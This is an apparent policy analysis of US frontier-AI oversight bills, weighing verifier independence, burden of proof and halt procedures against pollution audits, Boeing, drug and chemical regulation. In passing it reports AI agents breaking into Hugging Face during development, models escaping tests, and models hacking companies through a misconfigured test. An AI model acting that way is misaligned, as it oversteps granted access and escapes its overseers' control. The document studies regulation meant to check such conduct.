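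Duflo and colleagues made all their changes at once, so they can't say how much each one contributed. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when accuracy began to affect their pay, which suggests that this change mattered on its own. Duflo and colleagues also think the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, for example, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable to an auditor even with repeat checks.

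### From factories to AI companies

Central payment would be easy to copy, because a fund can pay an AI verifier just as it paid a pollution auditor. Random assignment is harder because few organizations can evaluate a frontier model, whereas the researchers could draw on 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. If three organizations are qualified and one has a conflict of interest, only two remain in the draw, though random assignment would still stop a developer from choosing the more lenient one.

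A small market also makes verifiers more dependent on each client. A Gujarat audit team could audit up to 15 plants a year, so losing one client cost a fully booked team about 7 percent of its fees. A verifier with four equally large AI clients would lose 25 percent of its fees if one left.

For frontier AI, the government should recheck part of every assessment. Gujarat could catch dishonest auditors quickly by rechecking 20 percent of their readings because they submitted so many. AI verifiers would do far fewer assessments. Suppose five developers each have two assessments a year, and one verifier does two of the ten. If each assessment has a 20 percent chance of being rechecked, that verifier has a 64 percent chance of getting through the year without a recheck. Having so few assessments would also make it practical to recheck part of each one.

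A second team can recheck only part of an AI verifier's work. It could rerun a sample of the tests to confirm that the first team reported them accurately, much as two teams can measure the same pollutant at the same chimney and compare the numbers. But two competent teams might look at the same evidence about a model and disagree on whether its risk is acceptable. Bonuses for accuracy would therefore make sense for the testing and reporting but not for the overall judgment.

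Plant owners also had good reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10 percent of the plants in the year before the experiment. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer might have to do little more than explain why it hadn't fixed a weakness, so honest reports would probably change its behavior less.

### Boeing's employees as government inspectors

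The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used a different arrangement for the Boeing 737 MAX, delegating much of the safety review to Boeing employees who represented the agency while remaining on the company's payroll. The U.S. House of Representatives' transportation committee investigated this arrangement after two of the airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

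The committee's September 2020 report found that this arrangement created inherent conflicts of interest. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Several of the representatives knew about the session but did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

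The committee's findings don't rule out delegation, since the FAA could hardly have checked every part of an airliner itself. Congress kept the system, but in December 2020 it required the FAA to approve each representative and made it illegal for a manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with the representatives' work. Government staff were not a complete safeguard either. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's urging.

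The closest parallel among the AI proposals is the internal team that each signatory of the White House accord promised to set up to check its own controls, although the accord also calls for an outside auditor. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have a weaker conflict of interest than an internal team, because they would work for separate organizations and have to report their findings to the government as well as to the developer.

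### Outsiders inside AI companies

After the July break-in at Hugging Face, two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated what OpenAI's agents had done and produced a 91-page account, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI*. No federal law required OpenAI to allow the investigation.

The amount of evidence was itself a problem. METR reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At one a minute, six people working 40 hours a week would need almost five weeks to read them all. The investigators used other AI agents to search for harmful actions, and Chen and colleagues note that the investigators acknowledged this method's limitations and biases. An examiner therefore needs tools and computing power as well as access, and has to test the tools.

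Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the break-in, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for signs that they are working against their developers, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. They could then examine how the company uses a model internally and whether its monitoring covers every use. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do the work itself, but the timing of the break-in supports its argument.

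Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and organization leaders published conditions for this work in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under these conditions, frontier companies should not own the evaluators, give them other significant business, or make payment depend on their findings. Evaluators should also have full control over what they write, and disclose how much access they had and on what terms.

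In October Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access, and METR will publish its own risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group in December 2025 to bring Anthropic's models to large companies. This appears to conflict with the Forum's rule against other significant business.

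The METR team has six researchers. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Bank examiners are also government employees who can demand records, whereas AI companies can limit their evaluators' access or stop using them. Employee-like access is much better than a few days with a finished model, but the developer can end it if the evaluators find something serious.

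Outside testers can also cause accidents. A misunderstanding with a testing partner let Anthropic's models hack three companies. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the misconfigured tests dated back to April, and that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems. The FRONTIER Act would make licensed verifiers liable only for willful misconduct, so a company hacked because a verifier carelessly left a test online would probably lose if it sued the verifier.

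### The case for competing verifiers

Supporters of private verification think competition can produce better examiners than a government agency can. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield, who proposed "regulatory markets" in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses. Dean Ball developed another version, and Fathom turned it into model legislation. Supporters reason that lawmakers understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it.

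Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government decides what safety outcome it wants and licensed organizations compete to check whether AI systems achieve it. A verifier that finds a better test can use it immediately, without waiting for an agency to rewrite its rules. Most of the expertise is now inside the companies being checked. The FRONTIER Act would create a profession outside them, attracting engineers, auditors and eventually insurers, according to an article in Fortune (2026). MLex (2026) reports that California is already building something similar after Governor Newsom approved two bills on independent AI audits and assessments.

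Competition helps only if it rewards accuracy, and in Gujarat it rewarded leniency. Under Fathom's proposal, the government could revoke a verifier's license if its work does not hold up in the field. But catastrophes are rare. If a careless verifier approved four models a year, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe, it would take 250 years on average for a catastrophe to expose it. The government would have to revoke licenses over smaller failures or bad results in repeat checks, so it would need competent testers of its own even if private firms did most of the work. Fathom also describes a framework that calls for pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators. Both measures would bring the market closer to Gujarat's reformed system.

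A September paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, warned about two other dangers. One is capture, in which an examiner comes to serve the companies it is supposed to check. The other is "regulatory moats", rules so costly to follow that they protect large companies from new competitors. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) describes the paper, which Bogen co-wrote after leading responsible-AI strategy at Meta. The article also notes that the industry's proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk and may miss harm to civil rights.

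The more serious danger is that verifiers will be captured by the companies they check. The few people who can evaluate a frontier model often come from the companies that build them, and may want to go back. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) argues for examiners who have little stake in the result and are free to decide what to investigate. That independence is hard to achieve when four or five companies are the only clients. The FRONTIER Act requires verification only of very large developers, which partly avoids shielding them from smaller competitors. But expensive licensing rules could also keep out new verifiers, and a market with only two verifiers would offer little of the competition that Fathom wants.

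Bogen's main complaint is that outside testers can't change how a company behaves without other tools to back them up. In Gujarat, the regulator's penalties provided that backing.

### Which bills address which failures

The bills cover some of these failures better than others.

| Failure | Provision that addresses it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors report what the client wants, as in Gujarat | FRONTIER: licenses that the government can revoke. Anthropic's draft: fees that do not depend on the result | The developer still picks and pays the examiner |
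| Inspectors on the company's payroll keep quiet, as at Boeing | FRONTIER: reports go to the developer and the government at the same time. SAFE: government evaluators | Government managers can overrule their own experts |
| Outsiders see only the finished model, as with many tests before the Hugging Face break-in | SAFE: tests before internal use | A model can escape during the test itself |
| A test setup exposes real companies | FRONTIER: the licensing rules could require secure test environments | The government would first have to write that requirement |
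| CAISI lacks money and independence | The Obernolte bill: authorized funding | The White House could still influence its findings |
| The developer ignores a bad finding | MONITOR: no release without approval. SAFE: the secretary may block a model | An official has to be willing to refuse |

The SAFE AI Act addresses the most failures, but its evaluators would work for an administration that has already drawn CAISI's staff closer to the White House. In *Send Them In*, Leicht proposes that the government secure access for outside evaluators instead of giving security agencies the main role. Access guaranteed by law would remove the biggest weakness of the present arrangements, which is that a developer can dismiss evaluators who displease it. Outside evaluators could also publish findings that a government office might prefer to keep quiet.

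Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would leave the choice of verifier to the developer. Taking that choice away seems the most useful change Congress could make. It could charge the largest developers a fee, pay verifiers from a common fund, and assign them by lottery among those with the right expertise and no conflict of interest. If five developers each had two assessments a year at $5 million per assessment, the fund would need $50 million a year. A company with $5 billion in revenue would pay $10 million, or 0.2 percent of its revenue. A lottery would also make it harder for an administration to assign a lenient verifier to a company it favored or a hostile one to a company it disliked.

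## Who must prove what when the government blocks a model

If an honest verifier reports that a developer's biosecurity filters are too weak, someone still has to decide to stop the model, and the developer can challenge that decision in court. Under the FRONTIER Act, the report would not be enough to suspend the model, because the commerce secretary could do so only for an imminent catastrophic risk. If the evidence is inconclusive, the developer might fail to satisfy its verifier and the government might still be unable to stop the release.

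The Hawley–Blumenthal bill partly avoids this problem because the government would only have to show that the developer withheld something the Energy Department requested, which is much easier to prove than danger.

### The default rule

If Congress does not specify who has the burden of proof, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 may determine it. According to the text on govinfo, "the proponent of a rule or order has the burden of proof" unless another statute provides otherwise. A developer applying for a license would normally have the burden, because it is asking for an order in its favor. An official who wants to halt a model already on sale would have the burden, because the official is asking for an order against the developer.

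The leading case on what that burden means is the US Supreme Court's *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). Under the Labor Department's "true doubt" rule for disability claims, the worker won if the evidence was evenly balanced. Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner, won benefits for black lung disease under the rule. The Court rejected it by six votes to three, concluding that "burden of proof" in 1946 meant the burden of persuasion, so a claimant must lose if the evidence is evenly balanced.

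In *Greenwich Collieries*, the Labor Department cited its own regulation giving claimants the benefit of all reasonable doubt, but the Court found the regulation too ambiguous to displace the default burden of proof. Officials might want a similar rule that gives the public the benefit of the doubt when they halt an AI model, but they would probably need Congress to write it.

Congress could also split the burden. A court decision reported in Environmental Law Reporter (1977) endorsed an arrangement from mine-safety cases in which the government presented evidence first and the mine operator then bore the burden of persuasion. *Greenwich Collieries* rejected that interpretation of the 1946 act, but a new statute could adopt the same arrangement for AI. It would suit frontier models fairly well, because officials would need some basis for acting and the developer, which holds most of the records,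 would have to answer.

The default applies only when a statute requires the agency to decide "on the record" after a hearing, according to an opinion reproduced by Environmental Law Reporter (2011). If a law said only that the secretary may block an unsafe model, the developer and the government could spend months arguing over who had the burden of proof. Nuclear licensing leaves less room for argument because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 2.325 Burden of proof* gives the burden to "the applicant or the proponent of an order" unless the presiding officer decides otherwise.

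### Two disputes over one model

Suppose the regulator under the MONITOR Act refuses to approve the pathogen model. If the developer had to persuade the regulator, its inconclusive test would count against it. The developer could sue, but under the ordinary rules for reviewing agency decisions, the judge would ask whether the regulator had considered the important evidence and given a sensible explanation, not whether the model is safe. If the regulator hadn't, the judge would usually send the application back for a new decision, and the model would stay off the market in the meantime.

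Under Anthropic's draft, the same model would already be on sale when the dispute began. Commerce officials would have to persuade a federal judge, who would presumably weigh the evidence directly. If the draft sets no standard of proof, the officials would probably have to show that the danger is more likely than not to be real. They would almost certainly lose if their only evidence were an inconclusive test.

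The FRONTIER Act falls between these designs. The secretary's order takes effect at once, but the secretary has the burden of proof at the developer's hearing. That burden is lighter than it sounds, because the secretary or a hearing officer the secretary chooses runs the hearing, and the secretary makes the final determination. The secretary needs "adequate evidence," which the House text does not define. Federal contracting rules use the same phrase for suspending a contractor, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, a lower standard than "more likely than not." In court, the developer would have to show that the final order was arbitrary or unlawful.

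| | License refused | FRONTIER emergency order | Halt by a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must persuade whom | Developer must persuade the regulator | Secretary has the burden at the department's own hearing | Commerce Department must persuade the judge |
| Model during the dispute | Off the market | Suspended or restricted | On the market |
| What the court decides | Whether the refusal was lawful and reasonable | Whether the order was lawful and reasonable | Whether the danger is real and imminent |
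| If the test is inconclusive | Developer probably loses | Outcome depends on the meaning of "imminent" | Government probably loses |

### How much danger is enough

A court can require the government to prove more about a danger than officials expected. In 1980 the Supreme Court reviewed a federal limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukemia, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had assumed that no exposure was safe and cut the workplace limit from 10 parts per million to 1. The lead opinion, for four justices, said the agency first had to show that exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk. A fifth justice rejected the new limit because he thought Congress had given the agency too much power.

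In the lead opinion, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be a significant risk, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapor might be. The opinion did not require exact calculations, and it allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported. The agency adopted the lower limit again in 1987, this time with estimates of the risk.

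An official who blocks a model because nobody can rule out that it would help with a pathogen is reasoning much as OSHA did with benzene. The benzene decision interpreted one workplace-safety statute, so it would not automatically decide an AI case, but a developer would cite it if Congress used general wording such as "necessary for safety". Congress could avoid the problem by stating that an inconclusive result on a specified test is enough to refuse a license. OSHA took seven years to restore its limit, and most AI models would be obsolete after a delay that long.

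### What "imminent" means

For 40 years, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They still respect discretion that Congress has granted an agency, and they defer heavily on technical facts. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Court said judges should generally be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. A judge would therefore decide what "imminent" means in an AI law but would probably accept much of what the secretary's experts concluded about the model.

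The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster, so the secretary could argue that any such risk is "present" as soon as it exists, even if the disaster might be years away. A developer would reply that this reading makes "imminent" almost meaningless, and that Congress must have intended a stricter test for an emergency power.

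Both sides have a reasonable case. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), about a law on hazardous waste, the Supreme Court required a threat that exists now but accepted that the harm might come later, which helps the secretary. Pesticide cases from the 1970s may offer a better definition of "imminent" for AI. In those cases, the federal appeals court in Washington asked whether serious harm was substantially likely during the year or two that normal proceedings would take. That test fits the purpose of an emergency order, which is to prevent harm that would happen before the ordinary process could finish.

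*Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the FRONTIER Act for requiring reports of many incidents but letting the government act only on large ones. A broad interpretation of "imminent" would let the secretary act on more of these reports. Under a narrow interpretation, officials could not act on a series of escapes until one looked likely to cause a catastrophe.

### How long a halt lasts before a judge sees it

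The FRONTIER Act normally requires the secretary to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order. The secretary can skip this if the danger leaves no time. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a similar emergency power in a law that let inspectors stop dangerous mining immediately, with a hearing for the company soon afterward.

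The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. If the developer asks on day 10 and the decision comes on day 40, the secretary has until day 45 to issue a final order. No judge can review the provisional order before the final one, although courts can hear constitutional claims against the law itself. A company earning $5 billion a year from the blocked model would have lost about $616 million by day 45. Requesting a hearing on day 1 would bring judicial review forward by only about a week if the secretary used all the available time.

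Once the developer sues, the judge must set a schedule within 10 days but has no deadline for ruling. The order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. A final order lapses after 90 days, so it might expire, or the secretary might replace it with a renewal, before the judge rules. The secretary must describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the order in the order itself, and must publish final orders with any necessary redactions. By contrast, when the Commerce Department cut off Fable 5 in June, it publicly disclosed no specific threat, the Atlantic Council notes.

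If officials must go to a judge first, the model stays in use while they prepare their case. The department would not have to wait for a trial, because federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours, usually for up to 14 days at first. But suppose it needs two weeks to assemble the evidence. If attackers make 50,000 dangerous requests a year, the figure used earlier for testing, the model would receive about 1,900 in that time, and safeguards that fail once in 1,000 requests would let about two through.

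Congress could let the secretary halt a model for seven days and require a judge's approval to extend the halt. That seems better than either bill's procedure, because the government could act immediately without keeping the developer out of court for up to 45 days. The judge would need access to technical experts, since a week is very little time to understand a frontier model.

### When the government misses a deadline

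A deadline often has less effect when the law doesn't say what happens if the agency misses it. In *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed an agency to act after missing a statutory deadline because Congress had not specified a consequence. If an AI law gave an agency 60 days to decide but stated no consequence for missing the deadline, a developer could still be waiting on day 61, and its only option would be to ask a court to order a decision.

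The June framework that the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized treats a missed deadline as permission to release. The FRONTIER Act's default depends on the stage. If the secretary never rules on the developer's hearing request, the provisional order expires and the developer can carry on. But if a developer asks the secretary to lift an order and gets no answer within the required 14 days, the order stays in force until it expires.

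Approval by silence can also leave opponents unable to challenge the outcome in court. In 2006 the Federal Communications Commission deadlocked 2–2 on Verizon's request for exemption from certain rules, so the request was granted automatically by law. Competitors sued, but the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2007 that there was no agency decision to review. A group that considered an AI model dangerous could face the same obstacle if the model reached the market because a regulator missed its deadline.

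Congress has also let people treat an agency's silence as a refusal. A person with an injury claim against the federal government can treat six months without a decision as a denial and go to court. An AI law that did the same would work much like the automatic referral to a judge suggested in the section on approval, except that the developer would have to sue. Because the regulator would have given no reasons, the judge would have to decide the application afresh or order the regulator to explain itself.

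### Release and internal use

A developer that cannot release its model may still be able to use it. The MONITOR Act's approval rule applies to release, so on the terms reported so far, a company could be refused a license and still use the model for its own research. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power also covers development and internal use, but the secretary's order has to restrict them specifically. If the order stopped only "deployment", employees could still use the model, and the company could still give outsiders access if it was mainly for developing or evaluating the model.

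Blocking release may be enough for the pathogen model if a few vetted employees use it under supervision. Blocking release would do much less about an agent that might escape, because that danger starts inside the company. The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap. Its definition of a covered incident excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, so an accident like the Hugging Face break-in apparently would not trigger the secretary's power.

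### Wording that would change the result

Congress could settle many of these disputes in advance by choosing its words carefully. The table gives sample wording, not quotations from the bills.

| Wording | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| "The developer must demonstrate that the model meets the standard" | Developer loses if the evidence is evenly balanced |
| "The secretary must demonstrate that the model presents a significant risk" | Government loses if the evidence is evenly balanced |
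| "After a hearing on the record" | Default burden under the 1946 act applies unless the law changes it |
| "May present a risk" instead of "presents a significant risk" | An inconclusive test might justify a halt |
| "Imminent, as defined by the secretary in regulations" | Judges give the secretary more room to define the word |
| "Deemed refused after 60 days" | Model stays off the market, and the developer can sue |
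| "Release or internal use" | A refusal covers the company's own use |

Who bears the burden of proof matters less than the test the law applies. A developer might easily prove that its model met a low standard, and the government might easily show that a model "may" be dangerous. A supporter of strict rules who could change only one phrase should probably change the one that sets how much danger justifies a halt, because the evidence will rarely be exactly balanced.

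### Constitutional objections

Developers could argue that compulsory risk reports violate their freedom of speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the part of a California children's online safety law that required companies to report on whether their services might expose children to harmful material, and to plan how to reduce that risk. The court objected to making companies give opinions about lawful speech and, in effect, act as censors. It objected even though the reports were confidential and companies had to give them to the state attorney general only on request.

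A report on whether a model can help make a virus is different because it concerns what a product can do, not which lawful opinions children should see. Courts also give the government more freedom to require companies to disclose plain facts about a product. A law would therefore be safest from legal challenge if it required test methods, results and records of incidents. A requirement to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable would be easier to challenge, though that explanation is what makes a safety case useful. Congress could reduce the legal risk by asking for a technical judgment against a published standard instead of the company's general opinion about harm to society.

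Inspections raise a separate problem under the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that a business could turn away a workplace-safety inspector who had no warrant. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it listed only four industries regulated closely enough for officials to inspect them without a warrant: liquor, guns, mining and junkyards. Companies would likely challenge an AI law that let government evaluators enter their premises at any time.

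This objection is easier to meet than the one about speech. An inspector can get an administrative warrant without suspecting a crime, by showing that a neutral inspection plan selected the company. Congress could also let a developer take its objections to a judge before facing a penalty. Evaluators who want to read customers' conversations may have a harder time. According to Lau and colleagues, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026 that police conducted a search when they compelled Google to hand over phone location data. Users could argue that their conversations with an AI model deserve at least as much protection.

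Developers will also want to protect trade secrets, such as training methods and model weights. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses data after promising to keep it confidential. But a company has a much weaker claim if it knew when it submitted the data that the government might disclose it. Monsanto had submitted its data to get pesticides approved, much as a developer would submit test results to get a license.

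The FRONTIER Act would exempt verifiers' reports from public-records requests and let developers redact trade secrets from the versions they publish. These protections should answer most of the objection about trade secrets, but they would make the evidence harder for outsiders to check. They could also make it harder for a later Congress to require more openness, because the government might have to compensate developers for publishing reports they had submitted under a promise of secrecy.

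## What proof-first rules did for drugs and chemicals

Critics say approval rules have slowed innovation in medicine, while supporters say the rules keep dangerous products off the market. Drugs and chemicals offer some evidence on both claims, because US law moved the burden of proof toward manufacturers in both industries. The drug and chemical rules differ in what a company must show and in what happens if the agency does nothing.

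| Rule | What lets a product onto the market | If the agency doesn't act in time |
|---|---|---|
| US drugs, 1938 | A safety application that the agency has not refused | Company may sell |
| US drugs, 1962 | The agency's finding that the drug is safe and effective | Company must wait |
| US medical devices similar to older ones | The agency's finding that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale | Company must wait |
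| US new chemicals, 1976 | A notice that the agency has not acted on within 90 days | Company may produce |
| US new chemicals, 2016 | The agency's finding on risk, often with an order restricting use | Company must wait |
| EU chemicals, 2006 | A registration file with the required data | Company may produce |

### Drugs before and after 1962

In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, that contained a poisonous solvent. It killed more than a hundred people in fifteen states, many of them children, as Asimov Press' *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs* recounts. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had at most 180 days to refuse an application; otherwise, the company could sell the drug. Manufacturers did not have to show that the drug worked.

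The 1962 amendments removed the time limit and required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, defined as evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies. Congress passed them after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in Europe. But *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, by the economist Peltzman (1973), points out that the FDA had kept thalidomide off the US market under the 1938 law. The old law's weakness was that it barely regulated testing, so doctors had received the drug for experimental use.

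Congress also required companies to submit their plans for human trials to the FDA, and let the agency change or stop a trial. This part of the law may be more relevant to AI than the better-known effectiveness rule, because the July break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test.

The new standard also applied to drugs that the FDA had approved between 1938 and 1962 based on safety alone. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* reports that by 1984 the agency had found 2,225 of these products effective and 1,051 ineffective, or about a third of those it had decided on. Another 167 were still pending.

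This is good evidence that market experience alone doesn't weed out useless products, since doctors had been prescribing many of these for years. It doesn't show that the products were dangerous, and some may have worked even though their makers couldn't prove it. The review was very slow, and according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, it never covered every older drug. FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* shows that some cases were still open after 2006, including one on amphetamines for obesity.

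### Peltzman's estimate of the cost

From 1951 to 1962, companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year, meaning drugs with an active ingredient nobody had sold before. From 1963 to 1970 the average was 16.1, a fall of 61 percent. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the new law, Peltzman fitted an equation to the years from 1948 to 1962:

n = a + bX + cP − kN

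Here n is the number of new drugs in a year, X and P measure recent prescription sales and spending on doctors, N is the number of new drugs introduced since 1945, and the other letters are constants. The equation assumes that companies want more drugs on the market as demand grows, and that each year they close a fraction k of the gap between the number they want and the number they have. Peltzman estimated k at 0.672, or about two-thirds.

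The equation predicted 41 new drugs per year after 1962. The actual number was about 25 lower, and Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the amendments. He concluded that consumers lost much more from missing useful drugs than they saved by avoiding ineffective ones, and that the net effect was like a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

Peltzman's method can't easily separate the law's effect from that of the thalidomide scare, which gave companies and doctors their own reasons to be cautious. His equation also rests on only 15 yearly observations. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. The equation attributes that fall to market conditions, but someone who trusts it less might measure the later fall from 27, which makes it 40 percent.

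Britain is a better check because it had the same scientific knowledge and its own thalidomide victims. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a fall of 54 percent relative to Britain. Peltzman's equation gives a 66 percent shortfall for the later period. The law therefore probably reduced the number of new drugs substantially, though perhaps by less than he thought.

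The number of drugs is also a poor measure of their value. Peltzman found that important new drugs' share of prescriptions a year after introduction fell from 1.58 to 0.57 percent. These figures leave out diuretics and oral contraceptives. With them included, he reports in a footnote, the share fell from 1.77 to 1.18 percent, a drop about half as steep. He considers the later drugs in those groups a spin-off from research done before the amendments.

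A more serious criticism is that his method of valuing drugs assumes doctors and patients learn a drug's true worth by using it, and that their later purchases reflect what they learned. The FDA's review makes that doubtful, because so many products still lacked good evidence of effectiveness after years on sale. Peltzman checked his conclusion against expert ratings of drugs, and it held. But this study leaves out safety, which he treated separately, so its cost estimate can't show whether a rule against catastrophes is worthwhile.

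According to a 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's site, people disagree about whether the FDA approves or rejects drugs too readily, and there is no obvious way to settle the question, partly because the answer depends on how people weigh risks against benefits. Review delays may be easier to reduce than that disagreement. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and review times fell substantially over the next decade, although they had begun to fall earlier.

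### Clearing a device because it resembles an old one

Since 1976, many medical devices have not needed full approval. A manufacturer can usually sell a moderate-risk device if the FDA agrees that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Supreme Court noted in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that this review took an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 hours for full approval.

The older device may never have had a full review, so a series of small changes can produce a very different device that nobody has tested on patients. DePuy's ASR hip implant reached the US market through this route without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after about 93,000 patients worldwide had received one, because too many were failing. In 2011, an Institute of Medicine committee recommended replacing the process. The recall shows that the process can let a faulty device through,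 but not how often. Comparing recall rates with those of fully approved devices would not settle that, because riskier devices usually need full approval.

A similarity rule for AI could let small increases in risk accumulate, though it would be tempting because developers release new versions so often. Suppose a regulator clears any model that gives novices no more than 20 percent more help with dangerous biology than the previous version did. After ten versions, a model could give 6.2 times as much help as the one the regulator examined. A safer rule would compare every new model with the last one that had a full review.

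Since 2022, the FDA has also been able to approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes to a product, and changes within the plan don't need a new application. The agency had let more than 800 AI-enabled medical devices onto the market by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that supports approval rules for frontier AI. Advance plans would suit routine adjustments to a frontier model, but they can't cover abilities that the developer doesn't expect.

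### Chemicals that nobody had to test

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 chemicals already in use stay on the market without requiring anyone to show they were safe. A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days in advance, but did not have to run any particular safety tests. To demand tests, the EPA usually needed evidence that a chemical might be dangerous, which was hard to get for a chemical nobody had tested. The vast majority of chemicals in use have never had a safety test, according to Rothschild (2024).

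Exempting older products from review can keep a dangerous chemical in use when a safer replacement has to be reviewed. An AI law that exempted existing models would carry less of this risk, since older models are usually less capable. But, as with licensing, the law would have to define when an upgraded model counts as a new one.

Asbestos, a fire-resistant mineral that causes lung cancer, became the main test of the EPA's power over older substances. The agency banned almost all asbestos products in 1989, after ten years of work and a review of more than a hundred studies. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The court's follow-up ruling that year left the ban in force only for products that nobody was making, importing or processing when the EPA issued the rule.

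The 1976 act told the EPA to use the "least burdensome" requirement that would give adequate protection. The judges concluded that the agency had to consider milder steps first, such as warning labels, and show that none of them would be enough. The EPA had compared a ban only with taking no further action.

The EPA estimated that its asbestos ban would cost $450 million to $800 million and save 202 lives, or 148 if future benefits were discounted. That is about $2 million to $5 million per life. But banning asbestos pipe would cost $43 million to $76 million per life saved, so the judges had good reason to examine the ban product by product. They also criticized the agency for counting lives saved only until 2000 and for ignoring the danger from substitutes that might also cause cancer.

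Rothschild reports that the EPA stopped trying to ban chemicals under the act after the decision. The ruling is the obvious explanation but may not be the only one, since the EPA could have tried again with a better analysis, as OSHA did after losing the benzene case.

The asbestos case shows how much one phrase can matter. The AI Kill Switch Act directs officials to consider milder steps before they shut a model down, a review they could finish fairly quickly. If Congress instead required the least burdensome effective measure, a developer could argue that officials had to rule out every filter, account check and partial restriction first.

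### What changed in 2016

In June 2016, Congress amended the chemicals act to remove the "least burdensome" requirement and to require the EPA to make a finding on every new chemical before a company can produce it. The EPA's *Day 90 Report* (2016) explains that under the old law, the agency would have "dropped" its review of a chemical if the only problem was missing information. Now it must issue an order restricting the chemical. If the agency misses its 90-day deadline, it must refund the fee, but the company still can't start production without a finding.

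The EPA restarted its review of 135 notices that were pending when the law passed. Within about three months, it had cleared 22 chemicals and organisms as not likely to present an unreasonable risk and reached interim findings against another 84 because they might present such a risk or there was too little information. The EPA expected to restrict more chemicals because the legal standard had changed, which is good evidence that the law was a direct cause. But the agency did not report how many of the 135 it would have restricted under the old standard.

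From 2017 to 2022, the EPA typically met its 90-day deadline for reviewing new chemicals less than 10 percent of the time, according to *New Chemicals Program* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. Of 19 manufacturers the GAO interviewed, 16 complained of delays, and six said the process gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. The interviews don't represent the whole industry, and the GAO did not check all the claims.

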